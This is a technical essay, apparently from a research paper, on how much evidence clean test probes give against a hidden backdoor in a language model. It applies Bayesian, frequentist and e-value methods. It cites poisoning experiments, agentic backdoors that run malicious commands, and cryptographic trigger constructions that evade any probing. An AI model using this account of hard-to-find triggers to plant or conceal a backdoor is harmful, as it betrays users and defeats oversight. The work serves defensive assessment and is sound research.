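Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker and inserted the poisoned documents themselves, so their result concerns the probability that an attempt works, not how often anyone tries. If attackers target one model in 1,000, poisoning adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the prior, even if every attempt succeeds. An easy attack may tempt more people to try, but estimating that effect requires evidence about attackers.

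The result also covers a simple behaviour, and Matsuoka points out that it does not establish that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to that case, with agents that run a malicious command when they meet a trigger. The attack survived later harmless training and worked better on larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary string, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set led a 4-billion-parameter agent to run the command at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of cases. These findings may justify a higher probability that an attempt succeeds, but they come from experiments in which the researchers were the attackers.

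### How much the starting probability matters

The table shows the probability of a backdoor after 300 clean probes, for three priors on its presence and three of the earlier assumptions about the hit rate.

| Prior probability of a backdoor | Hit rate uniform from 0 to 1 | Hit rate exactly 0.01 | Hit rate uniform in the logarithm, 10^-8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.07% |
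| 2% | 0.007% | 0.10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 14% |

The prior on presence clearly affects the answer, as each column of the table shows. With the running example's hit rate, the answer ranges from 1 in 20,000 to more than 1 in 100. Clean probes don't settle this disagreement, because they multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. The odds from a 20% prior start at 250 times the odds from a 0.1% prior and stay 250 times as high after any number of clean probes.

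That factor depends on the assumption about the hit rate, and that assumption can outweigh a tenfold difference in the starting probability. An assessor who starts at 20% and assumes a hit rate of 0.01 ends at 1.2%, while one who starts at 2% and uses the logarithmic prior ends at 1.3%.

### Beliefs about the trigger

Every assumption about the hit rate depends on a belief about what the trigger looks like. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with varied triggers. One trigger is the word "pls", and another is a phrase giving the year as 2027. Other models are triggered by references to Joe Biden, requests in Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of a particular famous person, whatever the wording.

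Suppose an assessor's 300 probes are varied everyday requests. Perhaps 5% contain a common word such as "pls" and 1% touch on a given famous person, but none contains a secret string of random characters. If the backdoor fires whenever its trigger appears, 300 clean probes practically rule out the common word as the trigger, cut the odds of the famous person twentyfold and provide no evidence against the secret string. Suppose two assessors both start with a 2% probability of a backdoor. The first thinks that 60% of backdoors would use a common word, 30% a person and 10% a secret string, and ends at 0.23%. The second swaps the figures for common words and secret strings, and ends at 1.2%. The difference comes entirely from their assumptions about which triggers attackers choose.

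Motive can help here because it affects the choice of trigger as well as the probability of an attempt. Someone who wants a model to fail for ordinary users needs a trigger that those users will supply, so ordinary probes have some chance of including it. Someone who plans to activate the backdoor personally can use a secret string. The way the backdoor is inserted also matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the success rate was 92.7% for an ordinary string and 10.5% for a rare one. If that holds more widely, an assessor who mainly fears poisoned web text should give more weight to ordinary triggers.

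A trigger can be easy to find with the right list of candidates. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, each on about 150 prompts, and identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had added the true trigger to the list themselves, and the search took about 3.6 million prompts. Microsoft found a way to shorten the list by prompting models with special formatting tokens, which tends to make backdoored models reproduce fragments of their poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. Its scanner needs the model's files, which the assessor in the running example does not have.

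### Stating only part of a prior

Reliability engineers have faced a similar problem with software that must almost never fail, such as protection systems in nuclear plants. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the parts of a prior that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many complete priors fit such a statement, so the assessor reports the result from the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question at hand.

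Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used the method to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A standard frequentist calculation by the RAND Corporation requires 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues assumed only a certain probability that the car had met a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, plus a tiny minimum fatality rate that no car could beat. The required distance was 69 million miles if the probability of having met the goal was 90%, and 476 million if it was 10%.

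The least favourable prior in this case has just two points. It puts the stated probability exactly at the design goal and the rest just above the human fatality rate, because a car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose. Someone who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. Someone who starts at 10% needs it to multiply them by 171. (The two kinds of 95% confidence mean different things, so the mileages are not answers to quite the same question.)

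A complete prior would require the assessor to add details that nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that adding them does little harm when data are plentiful but can be dangerous when the data contain few or no failures. They suggest basing the probability the assessor does state on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. No such record exists for language models and backdoors, so that probability is less well supported here than in the engineering cases.

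*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version, in which the assessor divides the possible failure rates into bands and gives a probability for each. The number of runs required can depend heavily on how the prior spreads probability within each band. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 runs without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor keeps only the uniform prior's probabilities for three bands and assumes the worst case within each, the requirement rises to 46,861 in one of the paper's examples.

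They also stress that no prior is conservative for every purpose, because the least favourable prior depends on the question. Two questions about the running example illustrate this.

### Two worst cases after 300 clean probes

Suppose the assessor is willing to state only that the probability of a backdoor, π, is 2%, and assumes nothing about its hit rate except that it is above zero. Let A be the Bayes factor for n clean probes, the average of (1 − q)^n over the possible hit rates. Bayes' rule gives:

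P(backdoor, after n clean probes) = πA / (1 − π + πA)

The posterior increases with A, which cannot exceed 1. If every plausible hit rate is close enough to zero, A is arbitrarily close to 1 and the posterior is arbitrarily close to π. Without assumptions about the trigger, the worst-case probability of a backdoor therefore stays at 2%, whether there have been 300 clean probes or 300 million.

The other question is whether the next input will produce a hit, if it comes from the same distribution as the probes. For a hit there must be a backdoor that stayed silent n times and then fires:

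P(next input gives a hit) = π × average of q(1 − q)^n / (1 − π + πA)

This is a ratio of two averages over the possible hit rates, so it cannot exceed the largest value that the same ratio takes at a single hit rate. The assessor therefore only has to find the hit rate q that makes the ratio largest. It lies between high rates, which the clean run has nearly ruled out, and very low rates, at which a backdoor would probably not fire on the next probe either. The maximum is at about q = 1/n, where (1 − q)^n is about 1/e, or 0.37, and the probability of a hit is roughly π/(en). For 300 probes the exact maximum is 0.0000248, or about 2.5 in 100,000. Before any probes the maximum was 2%, for a backdoor that fires on every probe, so the clean run has lowered it about 800-fold. Ten times as many clean probes would lower it about tenfold again.

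The two worst cases, a 2% probability of a backdoor and a hit rate of 1 in 300, cannot both be true after the probes. The probability stays at 2% only if the backdoor's hit rate is practically zero, in which case the next input is almost certainly safe. If the hit rate is 1 in 300, the probability has already fallen to 0.74%.

The low figure for the next input is also not reassuring over longer periods. The least favourable probability of at least one hit is about 0.5% over the next 300 inputs and returns to almost 2% over the next ten million, because a trigger too rare to appear in 300 probes can still appear in ten million inputs. These figures apply only if later inputs resemble the probes, and inputs containing an attacker's secret phrase would not.

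An assessor who can justify a stronger assumption about hit rates gets a lower worst-case probability of a backdoor. Suppose tests on models with planted backdoors support the claim that at least half of plausible backdoors have a hit rate of 0.01 or more. The worst-case probability after 300 clean probes is then 1.06%, compared with 2% without that assumption. If at least 90% of plausible backdoors have such a hit rate, it is 0.29%.

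### Are such priors arbitrary?

A critic can fairly object that the 2% is arbitrary, and that an assessor who wants a small posterior can choose a small prior. The least favourable priors are open to a different objection, because nobody believes that every possible backdoor has a hit rate of 1 in 300. Salako and Muhammad accept this. They treat the partial statements as the assessor's beliefs, and use the extreme prior only to find out what those statements can support.

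One reply to the first complaint is to report a range of priors, as in the table above, or to work backwards from a tolerable posterior. If an assessor can tolerate a 1% posterior probability of a backdoor, the clean run in the running example is enough for any prior probability up to 17%. Under the logarithmic prior on the hit rate, that limit falls to 1.5%. People who cannot agree on the prior probability of a backdoor may still agree on whether it is above or below such a limit.

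Another option is to report only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own prior odds. This works well when the hit rate is known. When it isn't, the ratio depends on someone's beliefs about the trigger, an assumption that is harder to see than the prior on whether a backdoor is present. The ratio is still useful if the assessor states the assumed hit rates beside it.

Robust Bayesian analysis calculates the lowest and highest posteriors that a set of priors allows. Salako and Muhammad check only whether the worst value is acceptable, and they distinguish this from robust analysis, which also measures the gap between the lowest and highest values. If the prior on presence is between 0.1% and 20% and the hit rate is a single value between 0.001 and 0.01, the posterior after 300 clean probes could be between 0.005% and 16%. Fixing the prior at 2% narrows the range to between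 0.10% and 1.5%. If the hit rate could be any value above zero, the range at the same prior would run from almost zero to 2%, and more clean probes would not lower its upper end.

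## What does a frequentist test say about the same probes?

A frequentist test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester rejects only if the data would be improbable if the claim were true. The obvious null hypothesis here is that the model has no backdoor. If probes never give false alarms, a model with no backdoor always produces a clean run, so the p-value of the 300 clean probes is 1 and the tester cannot reject the null hypothesis.

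Failing to reject the null hypothesis means little until the tester works out the test's power. In the running example, a single hit is enough to reject it, so the power is the chance that a backdoored model gives at least one hit, 1 − (1 − q1)^n. The last column of the table comes from Kaur.

| Hit rate of the backdoor | Chance of at least one hit in 300 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
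|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Guarding against false alarms lowers the test's power. If q0 is 0.001, a tester who rejects "no backdoor" after a single hit will flag 26% of untampered models. To keep that error below 5%, the tester must require at least two hits, which an untampered model produces in 3.7% of runs. The power against a backdoor with a 1% hit rate then falls from 95% to 80%.

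Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one takes many more probes. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts give only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. Finding "no significant difference" after a few hundred probes is therefore weak evidence that the suspect model is as safe as the trusted one.

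The tester's skill matters as well as the number of probes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler et al., 2026) tests two opposed null hypotheses: that the system performs adequately on every sizeable group of inputs, and that this auditor's search will eventually find a group on which it fails. Rejecting the second shows only that the system passed this audit. In the paper's simulations, faulty systems often passed when the auditor used a fixed sampling plan that was poor at finding the fault. The paper proves that passing shows a system to be sound only if the auditor would, given enough time, find any failure that exists. Its experiments count only failures that affect at least 5% of inputs, which excludes a secret trigger phrase.

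### What a clean run can reject

A tester can get more out of a clean run by reversing the null hypothesis and trying to reject "the hit rate is at least p". If the hit rate is p, n independent probes all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean run rejects every p for which this probability is 5% or less. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the smallest such value, which is the exact 95% upper bound on the hit rate:

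upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 probes the bound is 0.994%, so after a clean run the test rejects every hit rate above about 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use it for samples of more than 30, both to read reports of zero complications and to judge their own record.

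The bound above is one-sided, so it uses the whole 5% error allowance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use only half the allowance, even when no events occur, which would raise the bound for 300 clean probes to 1.22%.

A test that gives a low upper bound can also have a substantial chance of missing a rare event. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, tested whether AI agents could match a research result without seeing the experiments behind it. On each of two datasets, none of 96 attempts succeeded, which puts the success rate below 4.7% with 99% confidence. But if the true rate were 1%, 96 attempts would have only a 61.9% chance of including at least one success.

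### What the bound covers

The 1% figure is an upper bound on this model's hit rate for further probes drawn in the same way. It is not the probability of a backdoor, because an untampered model has a hit rate of zero and a backdoored one might have a hit rate of 0.5%, both below the bound. The bound also doesn't apply to how often a backdoor would fire in use, where the inputs may differ from the probes.

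Even for the probes themselves, the bound applies only to the average hit rate. Suppose the 300 probes consist of 15 from each of 20 trigger families (groups of similar triggers, such as dates or people's names). With 15 clean probes, the test rejects only hit rates above 18%. One family could therefore have a hit rate of almost 18% and the others zero, and the average would still be below 1%.

A frequentist bound also depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check of an AI evaluator on 20 components where there was nothing to find. The evaluator raised no false alarms, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate, below the 20% limit fixed in advance. Counting each component separately under each test condition makes 54 cases and lowers the bound to 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as only descriptive. The paper also limits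 its claim to components of the kind sampled.

Using the 1% upper bound as the hit rate in Bayes' rule would be circular. The bound is defined as the hit rate at which a clean run has a 5% probability, so the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 however many probes were run. Ten clean probes would seem to cut the odds of a backdoor twentyfold, just as 300 would. Winkler and colleagues warn that using 95% upper bounds in later calculations for the sake of caution can backfire, as it does here. The 0.01 in the running example is legitimate only if it comes from a source other than the clean run.

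### Sampling bounds for very rare events

A run of probes with no hits puts an upper bound on the hit rate but no useful lower bound, because the true rate could be zero. Nazeri and colleagues study this problem for a single fixed prompt, where only the model's reply is random. In one test, they gave a small Llama model a harmful request and sampled about 1,000 tokens of output. They saw no harmful replies, so the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method, put the probability of a harmful reply between 0 and 4.9%.

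They then found a better lower bound by searching the possible replies. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so its replies form a branching tree. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Their algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the sum cannot exceed the true probability. For the Llama model, the sum was about 6 in 10 million. This lower bound is certain, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval holds only at a stated confidence level. By the rule of three, sampling would need about five million clean replies to bring the upper bound down to the same size.

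The method has limited use for an assessor looking for a backdoor. It requires access to the model's internals, and it covers only one prompt, so it cannot show how the model would respond to a prompt containing an unknown trigger. A lower bound above zero on the probability of a harmful reply doesn't prove tampering. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this probability is rarely exactly zero even in well-aligned models, and some of their lower bounds are smaller than 1 in 10 trillion. The assessor would have to show that the probability is much higher than in a comparable untampered model.

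### Guaranteed error rates, but no probability for this model

The main attraction of the frequentist approach is that its error rates don't depend on a prior. Suppose a regulator approves every model whose 300 probes all come back clean. Among backdoored models with a hit rate of 1% or more, the regulator will on average approve fewer than 5%, however common backdoors are.

But the regulator cannot tell from this how many approved models have a backdoor. If 20 of 1,000 models have a backdoor with a 1% hit rate, about one of them will pass, along with all 980 untampered models. If 200 of the 1,000 have such a backdoor, about ten will pass, along with 800 untampered models. The share of approved models with a backdoor is about 1 in 1,000 in the first case and 1 in 80 in the second, although the test's error rate is the same. The regulator therefore needs a prior to calculate the probability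 that this particular model has a backdoor.

In the running example, the p-value and the likelihood ratio are the same number. For a hit rate of 0.01, both equal 0.99^300, or 0.049, because an untampered model is certain to produce a clean run. A frequentist rejects that hit rate at the 5% level, while a Bayesian cuts the odds of such a backdoor about twentyfold. The upper bounds are also close if the assessor starts with a uniform prior on a backdoored model's hit rate. After 300 clean probes, there is then a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.990%, compared with a frequentist 95% upper bound of 0.994%.

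The frequentist test and the Bayesian odds seem to conflict when there are a few hits. Suppose q0 is 0.001 and 300 probes give two hits. The p-value is 3.7%, so a frequentist rejects "no backdoor" at the 5% level. The likelihood ratio is 10² × (0.99/0.999)^298, or 6.7. This raises the probability of a backdoor from 2% to only 12%, so a Bayesian still thinks the model probably has no backdoor.

Both calculations are correct. If 20 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, about 36 untampered models and 16 backdoored ones would give two or more hits. Most rejections would therefore be mistakes, even though the test wrongly rejects fewer than 4% of untampered models. Models with exactly two hits are even more likely to be untampered, because most of the 16 backdoored ones would give three or more. The frequentist result is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not mean that the probability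 of a backdoor is 96%.

### Deciding when to stop

These p-values assume that the tester fixed the number of probes in advance. A tester might instead recalculate the p-value after every probe and announce a backdoor as soon as it falls below 5%. With a q0 of 0.001, one hit is then enough if it comes within the first 51 probes, and two are enough within the first 355. An untampered model has a 7.5% chance of failing within 300 probes under this rule, compared with 3.7% if the tester checks only once, after the last probe. The chance rises to about 11% within 800 probes. Zhou and colleagues note that a tester who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis.

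Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against deciding whether to collect more data after checking if the results so far are significant. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted doing it.

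The stopping plan can change the p-value even when the data are identical. Suppose two testers each run 300 probes and get two hits, the second of them on the last probe. One planned to run 300 probes, and the other planned to stop at the second hit. Both want to reject the hypothesis that the hit rate is at least 2%. For the tester with the fixed plan, the p-value is the probability of two or fewer hits in 300 probes, which is 6.0%. For the other, it is the probability that the second hit takes at least 300 probes, which is 1.7%. Only the tester who planned to stop at the second hit can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

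Their likelihood ratios are the same because, under each hypothesis, the observed sequence of hits and clean probes is equally likely with either plan. This holds only if the testers report every result and nothing except those results influenced when they stopped. A Bayesian assessor then doesn't need to know what the testers had planned.

A frequentist will still want to know how often a tester who can stop at any time will produce misleading evidence, and can use e-values to find out. An e-value is a non-negative statistic that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the amount a sceptic ends up with after betting one unit against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

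The likelihood ratio is a bet of this kind. With a q1 of 0.01 and a q0 of 0.001, each clean probe multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.991 and each hit multiplies it by 10. If the model has no backdoor, the average multiplier per probe is 0.999 × 0.991 + 0.001 × 10, or 1, so the sceptic breaks even on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The likelihood ratio in favour of a backdoor therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is no backdoor, no matter how often the tester looks. The same limit applies to a Bayes factor that averages over hit rates, because an average of fair bets is also fair. As *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) emphasises, the tester doesn't have to commit to a sample size.

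This freedom makes the test less sensitive. Two hits in 300 probes were enough for the fixed-sample test, but they give a likelihood ratio of 6.7, short of 20. The ratio would have reached 20 at some earlier point only if both hits had come within the first 179 probes.

A sceptic can also treat each probe as a bet against the claim that the hit rate is at least 1%. The sceptic's money grows by a factor of 1/0.99 with each clean probe and falls to zero at the first hit. It passes 20 times the starting stake after 299 clean probes. A model with a 1% hit rate would produce such a run 4.95% of the time, so Ville's limit of 5% is almost exact here. But Ramdas and colleagues advise against bets that can lose everything, because no later evidence can restore the money. A sceptic who allows for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would keep some money after an isolated hit, but would have only 15 times the stake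 after 300 clean probes.

Ville's inequality does not fully settle the argument about stopping, because the stopping rule still affects how often the evidence misleads, even though it doesn't change the likelihood ratio for a given set of results. With a q0 of 0.001, an untampered model has a 0.36% chance of producing a likelihood ratio of 20 or more at the end of 300 planned probes. The chance rises to 1.5% if the tester can stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20. A regulator who sets rules for many testers therefore has reason to care about the stopping rule, while an assessor with one complete set of results can rely on the likelihood ratio.

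The guarantee also depends on having the right false-alarm rate. If the judge's true rate is 1% and the tester assumes 0.1%, the likelihood ratio for an untampered model will grow just as it would for a backdoored one, and will eventually pass 20. Averaging over possible false-alarm rates doesn't solve the problem. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a Bayes factor is generally not an e-value when the null hypothesis covers several possibilities, and that default priors cause particular trouble. A tester can keep the guarantee by calculating a separate bet against each plausible false-alarm rate and reporting the smallest result.

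*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality allows a tester to stop or continue the same test, but does not by itself allow switching to a different one. In the betting framework of Ramdas and colleagues, a tester may switch to a new kind of probe as long as each new bet is fair given everything seen so far.

### Many triggers and one apparent hit

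A tester who tries more trigger families is more likely to get a hit by chance. Suppose again that there are 20 families with 15 probes each, q0 is 0.001, and the only hit comes from a date. An untampered model would produce at least one hit somewhere among the 20 families 26% of the time, though it would produce one among the 15 date probes only 1.5% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance by the number of tests, so each family has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. The date result, at 1.5%, is above that threshold and therefore not significant.

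A Bayesian makes a similar correction through the prior. Spreading the 2% probability of a backdoor evenly over the 20 families would give date triggers a prior probability of 0.1%. Evidence that multiplied their odds by nine would still leave that probability below 1%.

Clean results don't need this correction. If any family had a hit rate above 18%, its 15 probes would all come back clean less than 5% of the time, and the whole run would be clean no more often than that. If the whole run is clean, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that every family's hit rate is below 18%.

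The correction is needed again when some kinds of behaviour have appeared and others have not. Suppose a tester lists 50 kinds of odd output, sees ten of them in 300 probes, and wants an upper bound on the probability of the most common of the other 40. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a version of the rule of three for M kinds of event, ln(M/α)/n. With M = 50, it gives 2.3%. Using 40 instead would break the guarantee, because the same data determined which kinds remained unseen. They also prove that if the list of possible behaviours has no end, no useful bound calculated without looking at the data can be valid in every case.

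Multiple testing also occurs across audits. In Ning and colleagues' protocol, starting an audit uses up part of an error allowance fixed in advance, even if the testers never finish the audit.

Another remedy is to compare the highest score in a search with the highest scores from clean models, which had as many chances to score highly by accident. Khilar does this with a scan of model weights, setting the alarm threshold at the largest score among clean models. However, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold when Khilar trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, by the exact bound above.

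### A design with an exact false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is much easier to calculate when the tester planted the backdoors. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses planted backdoors to detect models that have trained on a benchmark's test questions. The benchmark's creators add questions that contain trigger phrases and assign each trigger a random answer option as its target. A model that trained on these questions tends to choose the target when the trigger appears. The creators count a backdoor as active if the target is the model's most frequent answer to the questions with that trigger.

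The creators choose each backdoor's target at random from K answer options, so an untampered model matches each target with probability 1/K, and its number of matches among B backdoors follows a binomial distribution. This is true even if the model favors certain answers, such as always choosing option A when unsure, because the targets are still random. With ten options, an untampered model would match at least seven of eight targets with probability 8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8, or 7.3 in 10 million. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on one benchmark, all five models trained on the test set matched at least seven of eight, while no clean model matched more than one. Testing with a single backdoor was much less reliable, and two of the five clean models matched its target by chance.

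An exact false-alarm rate does not guarantee high power. On a set of open-ended questions with four backdoors, one Llama model trained on the test data matched only two targets. An untampered model would match two or more 5.23% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would narrowly have failed to flag the trained model.

An assessor looking for someone else's backdoor cannot copy the design directly, because the attacker chose the trigger and the target, but can still use randomisation to test a suspected trigger. The assessor could take ten similar prompts, add the suspected phrase to five chosen at random, and add a harmless phrase of the same length to the rest. If the model misbehaves on exactly the five prompts with the suspected phrase, the p-value is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five prompts from ten. This calculation needs no estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate,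 provided the judge is blind to which prompts contained the suspected phrase.

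## Can a few probes find a rare trigger at all?

If the trigger can be any short phrase, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token triggers. Suppose the attacker picked one of these at random and the backdoor fires only on that exact phrase. A tester who tries 300 different three-token phrases then has a 3 in 10 trillion chance of including it. If none of them fires the backdoor, the odds of a backdoor are multiplied by 0.9999999999997, which leaves the prior odds of 1 to 49 unchanged to twelve decimal places. At a million probes a second, trying half of the phrases would take about 16 years, and finding nothing would only halve the odds.

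Longer probes don't help much. A random text of 10,000 tokens contains almost 10,000 overlapping three-token phrases, so 300 such texts would include about three million, which is still only 3 in a billion of all possible three-token phrases.

What matters is coverage, the share of plausible triggers that a set of probes would set off, with each trigger weighted by how plausible it is. If a backdoor always fires when its trigger appears, and the judge always notices, then:

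likelihood ratio of a clean run = 1 − coverage

The running example's likelihood ratio of 0.049 amounts to assuming that 300 probes cover 95% of plausible triggers. That assumption is far too optimistic if the trigger could be any phrase.

### A real trigger: Gaperon-8B

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of public French-English models in which they planted harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The team mixed 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger into the pretraining data and trained the models on each sample once. In tests on 1,000 documents, the 8-billion-parameter version switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%.

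*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in the wrong language. It fires almost every time the trigger appears, and any judge would notice the switch, so the only difficulty is including the trigger in a probe. The French trigger is nine tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give 10^45 sequences of that length.

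The trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered. Kulumba and colleagues tried all six orders. Five worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. But this makes the search only about six times easier. When they scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Other Latin phrases don't replace the trigger, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used ten fake ones for each language, matched to the real trigger in length, as its untriggered comparison.

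Even a strong hint would not help a tester with only a few probes. Suppose the tester knew that the trigger consisted of three Latin words from a list of 10,000. If their order doesn't matter, there are about 167 billion possible triggers, and 300 probes would cover about one in 555 million of them.

Gaperon-8B has two backdoors, but 300 ordinary English questions would almost certainly trigger neither. An assessor who assumed that each question had a 0.01 chance of triggering a backdoor, if one existed, would then cut the odds of a backdoor twentyfold.

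### Topics, dates and kinds of user

A trigger that is a topic, a date or a kind of user is much easier to find, because there are fewer candidates and a tester can write a probe for each. The table assumes that every candidate is equally plausible, that each of the 300 probes tests a different one until the list runs out, and that the backdoor always fires when its trigger appears.

| What the trigger is | Number of candidates | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
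|---|---|---|---|
| A year from 2000 to 2049 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| A topic from a list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| A single token | 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99% |
| A year, a topic and one of 20 languages, all together | 1,000,000 | 0.9997 | 2.00% |
| A three-token phrase | 10^15 | 0.9999999999997 | 2.00% |

A trigger can be rare in a test set and still easy to find. Srivastava gives the example of a language model tested on prompts that contain almost no toxic language and then used by people who write that way all the time. Random samples of those prompts would miss a backdoor triggered by abusive language, but a tester who thought of this could write twenty abusive prompts in a few minutes.

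A backdoor with a loosely defined trigger can also misfire often enough for ordinary probes to expose it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models with three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. On average, the backdoors fired on 84%, 76% and 89% of inputs with the trigger, but also on 12%, 18% and 9% of inputs without it. At a misfire rate of 9%, the chance that 300 probes without the trigger would all fail to set off the backdoor is less than one in a trillion. A careful attacker would try to reduce the misfires before releasing the model.

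An attacker can also make an easy trigger hard to find by combining conditions, as the fourth row of the table shows. Kaneko trained models to respond only when several chosen strings, up to ten, appeared together.

### What random and adaptive testers can learn

Srivastava asks how accurately anyone can estimate a model's risk in deployment from its outputs in testing. The tester has to allow for both a safe model with no trigger and an unsafe model that gives the same outputs except on trigger inputs, where its outputs are completely different. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs, where δ > ε. L is the difference in expected loss between triggered and untriggered inputs.

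If the tester draws m test inputs at random, any method of estimating the risk will, for at least one of the two models, have an expected error of at least:

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

A test input can distinguish the two models only if it is a trigger. All m inputs miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, and when they do, the tester has no evidence to tell the models apart. Any estimate close to the true risk of one model must then be far from the true risk of the other.

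When ε is the hit rate, the factor (1 − ε)^m is also the likelihood ratio of m clean probes. If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, 300 clean probes have a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which barely changes the odds. The error in the risk estimate is then at least 0.24δL. This bound is not tight, since ignoring the probes and always guessing the midpoint between the two risks would give an error of 0.5δL.

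Srivastava also calculates how many random queries are enough to include a trigger with probability 1 − η:

m = ln(1/η)/ε

For a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 inputs and a 95% chance of finding it, this gives about 30,000 queries, in line with the earlier power calculation. The failure probability η, here 5%, is the likelihood ratio of a clean run of that length, so 30,000 clean probes would divide the odds of this backdoor by 20.

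Choosing each probe in light of the earlier replies does not help against a set of triggers that Srivastava constructs. A random hash function gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. The numbers follow no pattern that the tester can exploit, so each new probe has probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The chance of any hit in m probes is therefore at most mε, and the likelihood ratio of a clean run is at least 1 − mε. For 300 probes and a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is again 0.97.

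Adapting probes to earlier replies doesn't help if the backdoored model answers untriggered inputs exactly as the safe model would. Until the first hit, the replies contain no clues, so the tester could have written the whole list of probes in advance. Srivastava lists this assumption of identical outputs among the limitations of the results. Real backdoors often do leave clues. Microsoft found that a fragment of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so a tester who stumbles on a weak version may be able to work towards the full one.

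The adaptive result is also less alarming than it may seem, because its lower bound on the error, (εL/4) × (1 − mε), contains ε where the bound for random sampling has δ. Triggers with no pattern are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. With a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, an assessor who assumed there was no extra risk would be wrong by only 0.0001L on average. A backdoor can be practically impossible to find and still fire often in use only if somebody in deployment knows something that the tester does not.

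### Triggers that only a secret key can produce

That person could hold a cryptographic key. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and a trapdoor one-way function can be reversed with a secret key. In Srivastava's construction, each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves when such a function turns the second string into the first. In deployment, someone with the key can trigger the backdoor every time by supplying a matching pair. A random pair matches with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of each string in bits. If n is 128, even a billion billion random probes would have only about a 3 in 10^21 chance of a hit. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore practically 1, and the probability of a backdoor stays at 2%.

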